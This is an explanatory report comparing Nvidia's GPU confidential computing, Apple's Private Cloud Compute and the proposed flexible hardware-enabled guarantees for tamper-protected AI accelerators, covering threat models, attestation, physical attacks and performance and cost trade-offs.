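Nvidia opened confidential computing to early users in July 2023 and released it generally in February 2024. At first, a confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU, which is too few for the largest models. A later mode let it use all eight GPUs in a server. That mode encrypted the connection to the main processor but not NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Nvidia said it left NVLink unencrypted for performance. Intel had also given up some protection for performance when it adapted SGX for servers.

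In 2023, Nertney wrote that encryption would defeat a tap on NVLink. The updated white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur's *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (2025), mentions only a tap on PCIe, the standard connection to the main processor. It still claims that everything entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, although it describes Hopper's NVLink as unencrypted.

Blackwell, the next generation, also encrypts NVLink. The white paper described this for up to eight GPUs in August 2025, but according to that month's release notes from Nvidia (2025), Blackwell still supported only one GPU per confidential virtual machine. By mid-2026, outside engineers were testing it on eight GPUs.

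Rubin extends the protected area to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, according to Nvidia's product page.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin (72-GPU rack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Connection to the main processor | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Connections between GPUs | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | Encrypted | Encrypted across the rack |
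| Stacked memory in the package | Unencrypted | Unencrypted | Not specified on the product page |

### One request, from prompt to reply

Before a server can answer anyone, the model's owner has to decide whether to trust it. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how this works for a model that arrives encrypted:

1. The GPU clears its memory, and its firmware agrees on a shared secret key with the driver in the confidential virtual machine.
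2. Software in the virtual machine collects signed reports from the main processor and the GPU. It sends them to a key broker, a service that holds the key to the model.
3. The broker has the reports compared with known good values. An Nvidia service can check the GPU's part.
4. If everything matches, the broker sends the key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the model inside protected memory.

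The server does this once, at start-up. After that, each request takes the following route:

1. The user's software encrypts the prompt and sends it over the network. Nvidia's system does not cover this step, so the application has to set up its own secure channel.
2. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt. The main processor encrypts its own memory using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP.
3. The GPU cannot read that memory. The processor therefore encrypts the prompt again with the shared key and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory that the whole machine can read.
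4. The GPU fetches the encrypted prompt, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its own memory.
5. The GPU runs the model on readable data. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they exchange partial results over NVLink.
6. Each piece of the reply returns through the bounce buffer to the virtual machine, which encrypts it for the user.

Both ends of the connection count the messages and use the count in the encryption. Identical messages therefore look different once encrypted, and an old message fails the receiver's check if an attacker sends it again. TDX and SEV-SNP lack this protection for the server's main memory.

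The encryption leaves some data readable, including the headers of the queue that carries commands to the GPU. The host can use these headers to see how many messages pass and how large they are.

### The physical attacks that Nvidia excludes

Nertney and Mandakolathur divide physical attacks into "basic" attacks, which the system should withstand, and "sophisticated" attacks, which are out of scope. They don't define the second group. Their example of a basic attack is an interposer on PCIe or on the server's DDR memory (the ordinary memory modules next to the main processor), and their goal is that neither leaks data or code.

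Nvidia can meet that goal on PCIe with its own encryption, but for DDR memory it depends on Intel and AMD, whose protection TEE.fail defeated. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their threat models, while Nvidia's white paper lists DDR interposers as a threat it covers. A customer who reads only Nvidia's paper would expect more protection than the main processor can give.

The virtual machine decrypts the model weights, and holds their key, in the server's main memory before it passes the weights to the GPU. A thief with an interposer may therefore not need to open the GPU.

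Nvidia disables the chip's debugging port in confidential mode. It also blocks access to the GPU's memory after a reset until the firmware has erased the contents, so an attacker can't restart the machine and read the previous customer's data. The white paper describes no mesh or sensor that would erase keys when someone opens the package, though even a one-dollar bank card has a simple form of this protection.

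### Whether the GPU encrypts its own memory

An Nvidia data-centre GPU keeps its data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. Published descriptions disagree about whether the GPU encrypts this memory, partly because of Nvidia's wording. In its article on AI factories, Nvidia promises "memory-encrypted AI workloads" on Hopper and Blackwell, and the 2025 white paper refers to keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories".

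The H100 does not encrypt its stacked memory, because Nvidia's engineers decided that memory inside the package was safe enough from common tools such as interposers. Instead, hardware firewalls stop the main processor and other GPUs from reading the protected area, and the circuits that copy data out of it encrypt the data first.

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) also describes Blackwell's HBM as unencrypted. Verma and Drean work at Tinfoil, which sells access to AI models running under confidential computing. Nvidia's release notes are consistent with this description. They mention encrypted memory for only one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips sit outside the package. For the B200, whose memory is inside the package, they mention only the encrypted transfers to the virtual machine.

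Nvidia is less clear about how Rubin protects data. On its product page, the company promises to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states" but doesn't specify whether it uses encryption or access rules. VentureBeat reports that the rack "encrypts every bus", which would cover the connections between components but not necessarily the memory inside each package.

Leaving HBM unencrypted is reasonable when defending against most thieves, who would have to open a package worth tens of thousands of dollars and tap microscopic wires while the chip is running. A state laboratory might be able to do this, and the weights of a leading model could be valuable enough to justify the effort.

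### What the protection costs in speed

Confidential mode barely slows calculations. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. But the servers tested could handle 13% to 27% fewer requests with confidential mode on.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports much smaller performance losses for a large Qwen model on B300 chips. Across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of users, the losses ranged from 1.0% to 7.5% and averaged 3.9%. Nvidia advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the 14 combinations reached 98%.

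Verma and Drean found some of the largest losses. On eight B300s, the Kimi K2.6 model produced text at only 52% of its normal rate when serving a single user with a short prompt. With 32 users and long prompts, it ran at 70%. Training also slowed considerably. The table compares full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead. The last column applies the earlier formula for large losses to an accelerator with an illustrative price of $30,000.

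| Workload | Hardware | Speed lost | Cost of replacing the lost speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, optimised software (Nvidia) | B300 | 1.0–7.5% | $300–$2,400 |
| Serving language models (Yin and Wang) | Two Blackwell systems | 13–27% | $4,500–$11,100 |
| Kimi K2.6, standard software (Verma and Drean) | 8 × B300 | 30–48% | $12,900–$27,700 |
| Full fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B (Verma and Drean) | 8 × B300 | 21.0% | $8,000 |
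| LoRA fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B (Verma and Drean) | 8 × B300 | 29.7% | $12,700 |
| Full fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B (Verma and Drean) | 8 × H200 | 18.0% | $6,600 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B (Verma and Drean) | 8 × H200 | 32.3% | $14,300 |

Most of Verma and Drean's figures come from a single run. Their comparison also switches the main processor's memory encryption on and off, so the GPU isn't responsible for all the loss. But they used B300 chips, Intel's TDX and the same version of the GPU driver as Nvidia, so much of the difference between their results and Nvidia's probably comes from the software that serves the model.

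That software constantly sends the GPU small commands, sometimes thousands for one step of a model. On a B300, confidential mode raises the time to issue each command from 7.4 to 26 microseconds. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands on the GPU and replaying it with a single instruction.

Reading the results can cause an even longer wait. Normally, the scheduling program requests each new piece of text and prepares the next step while that text is on its way. In confidential mode, the request can block the program until the text arrives, which leaves the GPU idle. Nvidia's engineers changed two popular serving programs, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, so that a separate thread waits instead. Verma and Drean measured losses as low as about 1% with software adapted this way.

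Large transfers slow down because the main processor has to encrypt the data in software. The speed of the fastest kind of transfer to a B300 fell from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11. Yin and Wang found that loading a model took 34 times as long. The delay would matter to a company that switches between models all day, but hardly to one that loads a model once and runs it for weeks.

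Each exchange between GPUs also takes longer, by roughly 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to bookkeeping in Nvidia's firmware. Encryption is not the main cause, since Hopper has a similar delay without encrypting NVLink in this mode.

Blackwell's stronger protection also reduces performance. On Hopper, the switches that connect the GPUs can read the data and add up partial results along the way. On Blackwell, the switches receive only encrypted data, so the customer no longer has to trust them, but the GPUs have to do the adding themselves. This is one reason why, on software that has not been adapted, confidential mode slows a fully loaded Blackwell server by 25% to 30%, compared with about 14% for Hopper.

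Some of these losses should shrink because Blackwell chips can encrypt data directly on the PCIe connection, which removes the bounce buffer. The main processor and the operating system have to support this too, and in June 2026 Verma and Drean were still waiting for Linux support.

### Rental prices and restrictions

Most customers rent accelerators. If a cloud company charges extra for a confidential server, the surcharge multiplies the cost of the lost speed:

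relative cost of the same work = (1 + surcharge) / (1 − share of speed lost)

If confidential computing added a hypothetical 10% to the hourly price, the same work would cost 14% more at the average performance loss in Nvidia's tests, and 39% more for the full fine-tuning of Llama on B300 chips. A customer who compared only hourly prices would see a 10% increase in both cases.

Nvidia also advertises that customers can move a model into confidential mode without changing any code, but its August 2025 release notes contain five pages of limitations. Many programming functions don't work, and others give misleading results. Developers can't use the usual tools for finding bottlenecks unless they switch to a special mode, and their use of that mode appears in the attestation report. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, customers have to restart the virtual machine to get new encryption keys.

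Confidential mode is incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, according to the release notes, and this is the most serious restriction for large AI developers. GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly, and training clusters use it to exchange results between servers. Nvidia's reference design for protecting proprietary models also leaves out training and fine-tuning. With these configurations, a developer could therefore protect a finished model more easily than the cluster that trained it, although the cluster holds the same weights.

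### What encrypting all the memory would cost

An accelerator could encrypt its HBM and check it for tampering, as the first SGX did with a PC's memory. SGX stored a counter and a tag for every 64 bytes because a processor can't predict what a program will read next. The tags alone took up 11% as much space as the data. Tags like these would take up about 31 gigabytes on a B300, which has 288 gigabytes of memory.

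AI models use memory much more regularly. The weights don't change while a model answers requests, and the chip reads them in large pieces in a fixed order. *MGX*, a 2022 design by Hua, Umar and colleagues, takes advantage of this in two ways:

- The accelerator works out each counter from its position in the program, such as the layer of the model it has reached. It doesn't need to store the counters in memory or protect them with a tree.
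- One tag covers a whole piece of data instead of 64 bytes. With one tag for every 4 kilobytes, the B300's tags would need only half a gigabyte.

In the team's experiments, conventional protection slowed AI accelerators by an average of 28%, and MGX reduced this to 4%. On a $30,000 accelerator, that would cut the cost of the lost speed from about $11,700 to $1,250.

The encryption circuits also take up chip area. A typical engine encrypts 16 bytes per clock cycle, or 32 gigabytes per second at 2 GHz. The B300's memory moves about 8,000 gigabytes per second, so encrypting that traffic would take about 250 engines, compared with two for its PCIe connection. *SeDA* (2025) proposes an encryption method that uses the hardware more efficiently. It also sizes the protected blocks of data to suit each layer of the model and checks integrity at several levels, which reduces or eliminates the extra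 memory traffic. The paper reports that this design lowers the performance overhead by more than 12% on both server chips and small devices.

These designs are meant for accelerators built only for neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs run many kinds of programs, and even language models have become less predictable. Some use different weights for different words, and all of them keep a growing record of the conversation. A GPU might therefore need stored counters for part of its memory, and its slowdown could exceed 4%.

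The research suggests that the slowdown from encrypting HBM is not a decisive argument against it, because standard serving software already loses far more speed in confidential mode. The larger obstacle may be that few customers fear an attacker who can tap wires inside a chip package, so Nvidia would be adding hundreds of encryption engines to every chip to benefit only those few.

### Confidential Bare Metal

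In October 2026, Nvidia introduced a version for that smaller group, called Confidential Bare Metal. It lets developers of frontier models run their models on dedicated servers in other companies' data centres, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). "Bare metal" means that the customer rents the whole machine instead of a virtual one. The developer controls the software on it and checks the attestation, so the data centre's owner should not be able to read the model.

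Nvidia also extended confidential computing to its Grace Blackwell racks of 72 GPUs and to two eight-GPU Rubin systems. Google Cloud is adding support on servers with the GB300 version of that rack, and the AI developer Cohere plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in its Model Vault service. CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure and several other cloud companies support Nvidia's confidential computing more generally.

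The launch shows that Nvidia expects model developers to want protection from the companies that house their servers. It is weaker evidence of how much they will pay. Sina names only one model developer, Cohere, and describes a plan rather than a purchase. The product also runs on hardware that Nvidia already sells, so offering it probably cost the company far less than a new chip with tamper sensors would.

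Developers may want this protection as much to win sales as to prevent theft. They usually keep their weights secret by letting customers use a model only over the internet. Many companies would rather process sensitive data on their own machines, which can also make costs more predictable, according to Nvidia's reference design. A developer who can trust the customer's hardware can sell to these companies without handing over a readable copy of the model. SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, already protects its weights this way on Dell systems at customers' sites. Nvidia's product page also lists Apple, which plans to use the GPUs for some of its AI features.

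Confidential computing brings in revenue for such a developer, so even a 20% slowdown might be worth accepting. Unlike the American banks and shops that switched to chip cards, a model developer could have a commercial reason to buy protection even if no rule requires it.

Selling models this way also makes the excluded attacks more important. The developer needs protection from the customer, who owns the building, employs the guards and can keep the machine for years, and so has the best opportunity to attach an interposer to the machine's memory.

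## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: a buyer that wanted more than the market sold

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the server system that answers AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle alone. When Apple introduced it in June 2024, it promised that nobody but the user, not even Apple, could read those requests. The confidential computing products then on sale did not support such a promise against someone who could open a server, and Apple built its own servers around its own chips. Two years later it extended the system to Nvidia accelerators in Google's data centres. Those accelerators have no tamper response, so Apple tried to limit the physical risk mainly by keeping track of the machines.

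### Why Apple built its own servers

Apple protects its customers' most sensitive data with end-to-end encryption, so its servers pass on data they can't read. But a server that runs a language model has to read the prompt. Methods of computing on encrypted data exist, but they are too slow for large models, according to *PCC* (2024), a review of Apple's design by the security company Trail of Bits.

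Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, lists the problems with an ordinary cloud service. Outsiders can't check a company's promise not to record requests, and users can't tell which software a server is running. During an outage, administrators can usually log in to a server and copy whatever is on it.

Confidential computing deals with some of this. Dark Reading reported that in 2024 Microsoft's cloud was offering AMD, Intel and Nvidia versions in preview. But the suppliers excluded skilled physical attackers. When the security company NCC Group reviewed Confidential Space, Google's confidential computing product, it excluded attacks that require physical access to the processor. Apple's threat model included an attacker with physical access and enough expertise to defeat some of the chip's protections. Trail of Bits praised Apple for this, because designers of AI systems sometimes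 overlook the physical layer.

Apple could also start from the chips in its phones and computers. These already included a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that holds keys and checks software at start-up.

### What rests on the chip and what rests on procedure

Apple set five requirements for the system.

| Requirement | Meaning | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards | Software that deletes the data; new storage keys from the Secure Enclave at every restart |
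| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits take the place of company policy | Signed code; decryption keys that nobody can copy out of the Secure Enclave |
| No privileged runtime access | Administrators have no emergency way in | Software without remote login or general-purpose logs |
| Non-targetability | Nobody can attack one chosen user without attacking the whole system | Inspection, sealed delivery and anonymous routing |
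| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can check the software that is running | Attestation by the chip; publication of the software; researchers who study it |

Apple meets the first three requirements mostly through the chip and its software. Its defense against physical attackers falls under the fourth, non-targetability, and consists largely of procedures.

At the factory, Apple records each server's components and photographs them at high resolution, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. Apple does not say in its announcement whether the switch erases anything. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare it with records from independent sources while an outside observer watches. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys, and users' devices refuse to send data to a server without one.

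An audit report that Apple (2026) published describes the last step. People from three separate teams must take part before Apple can issue certificates. Each server has to pass five checks, and one session may cover thousands of servers. Offline hardware security modules sign the certificates, so Apple used tamper-protected hardware for these few devices but not for the servers themselves. Ernst & Young, the auditor, found that the controls worked throughout the year to April 2026.

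Some of the servers are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and the auditor did not examine those companies' physical security. Apple reads the companies' own audit reports once a year.

### Hiding the user from the machine

Apple assumes that an expert attacker might still break into a few servers, so it tries to make those servers useless for spying on a particular person, a goal it calls target diffusion. Each request passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address. The request carries a single-use token that shows the device may use the service without identifying its owner. A load balancer, which distributes the work, proposes a small group of servers without knowing who is asking, and the device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.

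Suppose the fleet has 10,000 servers and a device encrypts each request for 20 of them (both numbers are invented). One compromised server could then decrypt 0.2% of all requests. If someone sent ten requests a day, the server could decrypt about seven a year. The attacker couldn't choose in advance whose requests to collect.

This depends on details in which outsiders have found flaws. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices. A device obtains a long-lived token and exchanges it for batches of single-use ones. The researchers found that a value stored with each single-use token links it to the long-lived one. Only the server that processes the request receives everything needed to make the link, but a physical attacker would have broken into that same server. The attacker could tell which requests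 came from the same device, though not whose device it was.

The same researchers could use a "single-use" token two to five times. They also found that Apple's servers did not check the signature on the long-lived token, although the published source code contains that check. Neither flaw exposes anyone's prompts, but the second is awkward because users are supposed to rely on inspection, and someone who had read only the source code would have believed the check was active.

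Trail of Bits also doubted Apple's claim that outsiders can use statistics to detect a load balancer that favours compromised servers. According to the review, an attacker who controlled the load balancer could probably fake those statistics too, unless the outsiders measured the network traffic itself.

### Can outsiders hold Apple to its promise?

Apple records a fingerprint of every software release in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. Devices send data only to servers that attest to running a listed release. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days, so a release may handle requests for weeks before any outsider examines it. SecurityWeek reported that researchers who find serious flaws can earn $50,000 to $1 million. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that Apple made that payment in August 2026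 for a flaw that let an attacker write files with full system privileges.

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't reveal everything the program does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this on a simulated version of the system. They wrote two photo-processing programs and listed both in the log. Both passed the same checks and returned identical images for 27 photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 kilobytes per image, enough to reconstruct a small version of the photograph almost perfectly. The researchers could approve this program themselves, whereas in the real system Apple would have to approve it and then publish it for anyone to inspect. That requirement is a considerable deterrent, but it doesn't make running such a program technically impossible.

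Apple also controls the attestation keys, as Trail of Bits pointed out. Nobody outside the company can confirm that the published source code compiles to the software on the servers, because Apple does not offer reproducible builds. Users therefore still have to trust Apple to some extent, and their main reason to do so is that Apple would risk being caught if it deceived them.

### The move to Google Cloud

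In June 2026, Apple announced that its most demanding AI features would run on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs in Google's data centres. Apple's own servers continue to handle other requests. In Google's account, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), the servers in its data centres combine Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing with Google's Titan chip, which is the root of trust for each server as a whole. According to Google Cloud, Titan measures the firmware as the machine starts, and the machine can use its stored credential only if the measurements are as expected.

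Critics thought Apple made the move out of necessity. The new Siri runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini model (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*), and the two companies had signed a multi-year agreement in January. In InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, systems architect Jonathan Sandhu called Apple's design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem". Sandhu is probably right about why Apple chose Google, but dependence on Google's models doesn't fully explain the choice of hardware, since Apple could in principle run a Gemini-derived model on its own chips. Apple presumably also needed more computing power than those chips could supply. Dawson (2026), in *Apple and NVIDIA Partner on Apple’s Third Generation of Private Cloud Compute*, adds that Apple saves the expense of building more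 of its own servers.

Apple did not accept the standard product. Its paper *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple must verify all the software on the server, including the host system that a cloud company normally keeps private. Google worked with Apple on an open-source version of that host software. Apple then made two additions aimed at the hardware.

Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in its fleet, and nobody can delete or change an entry without leaving evidence. Apple calls the ledger cryptographically verifiable, but the announcement does not say who outside the company may inspect it.

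If a component could leak user data when compromised, Apple requires its attestation to use roots of trust from at least two independent vendors. An attacker who has stolen one vendor's key then can't use that key alone to pass off a fake machine as genuine.

These additions respond to the attacks with stolen attestation keys described earlier, but they offer less protection against someone who tampers with a genuine server in the fleet.

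| Physical attack | Record of machines | Two vendors' roots of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a server with a different one | Reveals a machine that is not on the list | Attacker needs valid credentials from both vendors |
| Forging reports with a key stolen elsewhere | Reveals a processor that is not on the list | Attacker needs a second vendor's key |
| Adding an interposer to a listed server | No protection | No protection against reading the memory |
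| Opening the GPU's package | No protection | No protection |

An interposer hidden in a server during delivery would not change the identity of any listed part. Apple's factory photographs might reveal such a device in one of its own servers, but the 2026 announcement does not mention photographing Google's. The move probably also made this attack easier because Apple's computer chips have their working memory inside the processor's package, whereas Intel's servers use separate memory modules. According to Dawson, confidential computing still doesn't stop basic physical attacks such as monitoring the memory connection, removing chilled memory chips and plugging in malicious devices.

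The two vendors may also be less independent than they appear. If they are Google and Intel, Google supplies one root of trust and has physical possession of the other. An outside attacker would have to defeat both, but a dishonest Google would only have to extract Intel's key. Google has strong commercial reasons not to try this. Sandhu worried that a government might order it to, and he noted that Apple has fought such orders in court while Google has "a different history". The Hacker News (2025) reported that NCC Group reached a similar conclusion about Private AI Compute, Google's counterpart to Apple's system, finding the data well protected from outsiders "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

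Apple also said in June that the Google version would get its full set of protections gradually, over a summer preview. *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a response on the security blog flyingpenguin, objected that Apple was making its old promise for hardware that lacked Apple's Secure Enclave and did not yet have all the protections.

### Tracking is cheaper than tamper response

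Apple has not published what any of this cost, and its financial terms with Google are secret. Inspection takes staff time for each server but doesn't trap heat or slow the chip. If checking and certifying a server with eight GPUs took 20 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $2,000. A tamper-responding cover that slowed eight $30,000 accelerators by 5% would cost about $12,600 in lost speed alone. Apple loses some speed to Nvidia's confidential mode in either case.

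The calculation leaves out the fixed costs, which include new host software, the public log, the research tools and the bounties. A company of Apple's size can afford them and can persuade Google to open up its host software. A smaller buyer probably can't do either, and would benefit more from a chip with the protection built in.

Apple's 2026 decision is little evidence that tamper-responding accelerators are unnecessary, because nobody sold one. The 2024 decision is better evidence, because Apple was designing its own servers and chips, had included skilled physical attackers in its threat model, and still settled for a switch on the case. Even this doesn't prove that Apple thought a sealed, self-erasing package worthless, since adding one might have delayed the launch by years. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Apple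 considers confidential computing insufficient without supply-chain protection and measures against targeting. A supplier could reasonably conclude that Apple would pay something for stronger hardware but would buy the accelerators without it.

The approach suits Apple because the company has to protect users' requests, which are spread over thousands of servers. Each server holds only a few requests for a short time, so an attacker gains little by breaking into one server. None of the five requirements concerns theft of the model, and a thief who wants the weights doesn't have to find a particular user or steer any requests.

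## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: a costed proposal for tamper-protected AI chips

Apple could inspect its own servers and persuade Google to open up its host software. Two rival states that had agreed to limit AI training would find it much harder to check each other's machines, because each would own and guard its own. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, published by James Petrie and Onni Aarne in April 2025, proposes sealing an AI accelerator in a protective enclosure with a smaller chip that checks what the accelerator does. Petrie and Aarne call the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG.

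*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that David Dalrymple developed the original concept and that the British research agency ARIA commissioned the study. Petrie and Aarne also estimated how much money, labour and time the design would take. Most of their figures are rough guesses, but they allow a comparison with the cost of protection in the earlier cases.

### How the smaller chip checks the accelerator

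Petrie and Aarne call the smaller chip the guarantee processor. In their preferred design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through it. It can sign a statement that the accelerator followed an agreed rule, so the owner doesn't have to show anyone the model or the training data.

Suppose two states agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. A developer could try to hide a larger run by spreading it over many accelerators. The design prevents this with a count that travels with the data:

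1. Each guarantee processor starts at zero and counts the operations its own accelerator performs.
2. When the accelerator sends data to another, the guarantee processor attaches a list of every count it knows.
3. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new accelerators to its own list. If an accelerator is already there, it keeps the higher count.
4. The sum of the list shows how many operations could have contributed to the result.

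A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and records a total of 3,000. When the first accelerator gets the answer back, adding that total to its own 2,000 gives 5,000 instead of 3,000. The list prevents this and takes up only about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators.

A developer could also stop at the limit, save the half-trained model and load it again as new data. To counter this, either an auditor would have to vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or the system would have to delay it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations this way would take at least 30 months.

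The guarantee processor also needs a way to confirm that the accelerator is doing the declared work. It could repeat a random sample of the calculations. For this, the paper suggests giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which has 192 computing units.

The guarantees are flexible because the rules can change through software updates. An update could require signatures from several states, so no single state could impose a rule on the others. The guarantee processor could also stop the accelerator unless a new licence arrived every few months.

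Software on existing chips could do part of this sooner. A TEE can sign a record of the programs used in training, but the owner can run a different program and leave it out of the record. In 2026, Ansari still rated this use of TEEs as needing research. Purely mathematical proofs would need no special hardware, but for AI they still require an enormous amount of computation, according to Ammann and Dalrymple in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*.

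### Seals, self-generated keys and alarms

The guarantee processor is useless if the owner can disconnect it, so the design depends on the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne consider three main types.

**Seals and cameras** are the simplest option. Data centres already have cameras, and nuclear inspectors have long used seals, although researchers have reportedly defeated some Cold War designs. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting such methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years and could produce a usable design within one to three years.

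**A cover that generates the key**, the PUF design described earlier, loses the key when damaged. But generating the key may take seconds, and an attack on a running chip may require a response within milliseconds. Losing the key must also disable the accelerator. The manufacturer could arrange this by encrypting the accelerator's firmware with the key, but then a single employee could unlock every chip by leaking an unencrypted copy.

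**A mesh with an alarm** works much like the IBM 4758's membrane and sensors. For larger enclosures, the designers could detect tampering by measuring how radio waves travel inside. Tests of one radio prototype used only metal probes, and *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker could build a copy of the enclosure to learn what the sensor would detect.

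When the enclosure detects tampering, erasing the keys is enough to protect secret data but not to enforce a promise about future use. An owner who no longer cares about the signed statements could bypass the guarantee processor and keep using the accelerator. To enforce the promise, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator permanently. States would worry that a rival might trigger this remotely, so the design keeps the alarm circuit separate from the guarantee processor and its updates.

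### Chip, board, tray or rack

The enclosure could surround anything from one chip to a whole data centre.

| What it encloses | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | An attacker would probably need chip-laboratory tools; protection can start early in the supply chain | The cover must be thin and conduct heat well; the chipmaker has to help |
| Accelerator board | A fault or break-in affects only one accelerator | Each type of board needs its own design |
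| Server tray | The enclosure can follow standard dimensions | One fault can affect several accelerators |
| Rack | Quick to design; the fastest connections stay inside | One break-in exposes up to 72 accelerators; repairs are frequent |

Data that crosses the boundary needs encryption, so a smaller enclosure requires more of it. Petrie and Aarne estimated this cost for Nvidia's H100, assuming 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte:

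share of computing power = bytes per second × 75 / operations per second

The H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second. Its NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second, and encrypting that traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting its PCIe traffic would take 0.5%, and encrypting the traffic to its stacked memory would take 11%. An enclosure around the chip's package contains the memory, so only the NVLink and PCIe traffic would need encryption. With an enclosure around a whole rack, only the network traffic outside the rack would need it.

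Dedicated encryption circuits would lower these figures. Blackwell chips can already encrypt NVLink, so some of the engineering is done. But the estimate covers only the calculations, and most of the slowdown in Nvidia's confidential mode comes from waiting and bookkeeping, so the real loss could be larger.

The paper's preferred way to avoid redesigning the accelerator is to replace the network card, which connects it to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia racks. The new card would have to inspect up to 800 gigabits of traffic per second, and soon perhaps twice that. Large cloud companies would also have to replace some of their own network and encryption equipment, which would probably be costly, according to the paper.

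### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A Blackwell accelerator gives off hundreds of times as much heat as the processor in IBM's card, so a cover between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be extremely thin. An enclosure around both the chip and the plate would need openings for air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. A liquid-cooled system could keep its own coolant in a closed loop and pass the heat to a second loop at the enclosure wall. Neither suggestion is a tested product, and Petrie and Aarne don't estimate the added cost or any loss of speed.

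Repairs are a bigger problem for racks than for single boards. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. That is at most about 360 hardware faults, or 15 a year per 100 accelerators. Many faults need only a restart. If one in ten required someone to open the machine (an invented share), an enclosure around one accelerator would have a 6% chance of having to be opened for a repair over four years, while one around a rack of 72 would have to be opened about once a year.

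The operator could seal in spare accelerators instead of repairing broken ones. Under the same assumption, a rack would need four or five spares, about 6% of its accelerators, to cover the average number of failures over four years. Spares are also harder to use in systems such as Google's, where the chips form a grid and one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

False alarms could be even more expensive. Petrie and Aarne want them to be rare but don't set a maximum rate. At the rate assumed in the opening cost example, they would cost 2% of the purchase price over four years. If an alarm disabled a whole rack, the owner could lose 72 accelerators, worth about $2.2 million at $30,000 each. An alarm that only erased keys would cost far less if inspectors could check the machine and put it back into service.

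### What buyers might tolerate

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2%, rising to 5% if regulation required it and 20% if the project had high-level support. Designers would aim to stay within these limits, but nobody has yet shown what a finished flexHEG would cost. The table applies the percentages to a $30,000 accelerator. The allowance would be larger if they applied to the cost of the whole data centre.

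| Situation | Tolerable increase | On a $30,000 accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1–2% | $300–$600 |
| Required by regulation | 5% | $1,500 |
| High-level support | 20% | $6,000 |

The normal allowance is very tight, since false alarms at the rate above would use up all $600. Even in Nvidia's own tests, confidential mode slowed accelerators by an average of 3.9%, although customers can turn it off. A flexHEG meant to enforce a treaty would have to stay on, so its owner would lose speed on every job. The 5% allowance might cover a sealed board with few false alarms, but probably not a sealed rack with enough spares.

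Development should be a smaller obstacle. The paper estimates that a major effort by an outside organisation would cost $10 million to $100 million. That is $10 to $100 per accelerator if spread over a million of them, or $100 to $1,000 if spread over 100,000, so a project at the top of the range would exceed the normal allowance unless it reached a large share of the market.

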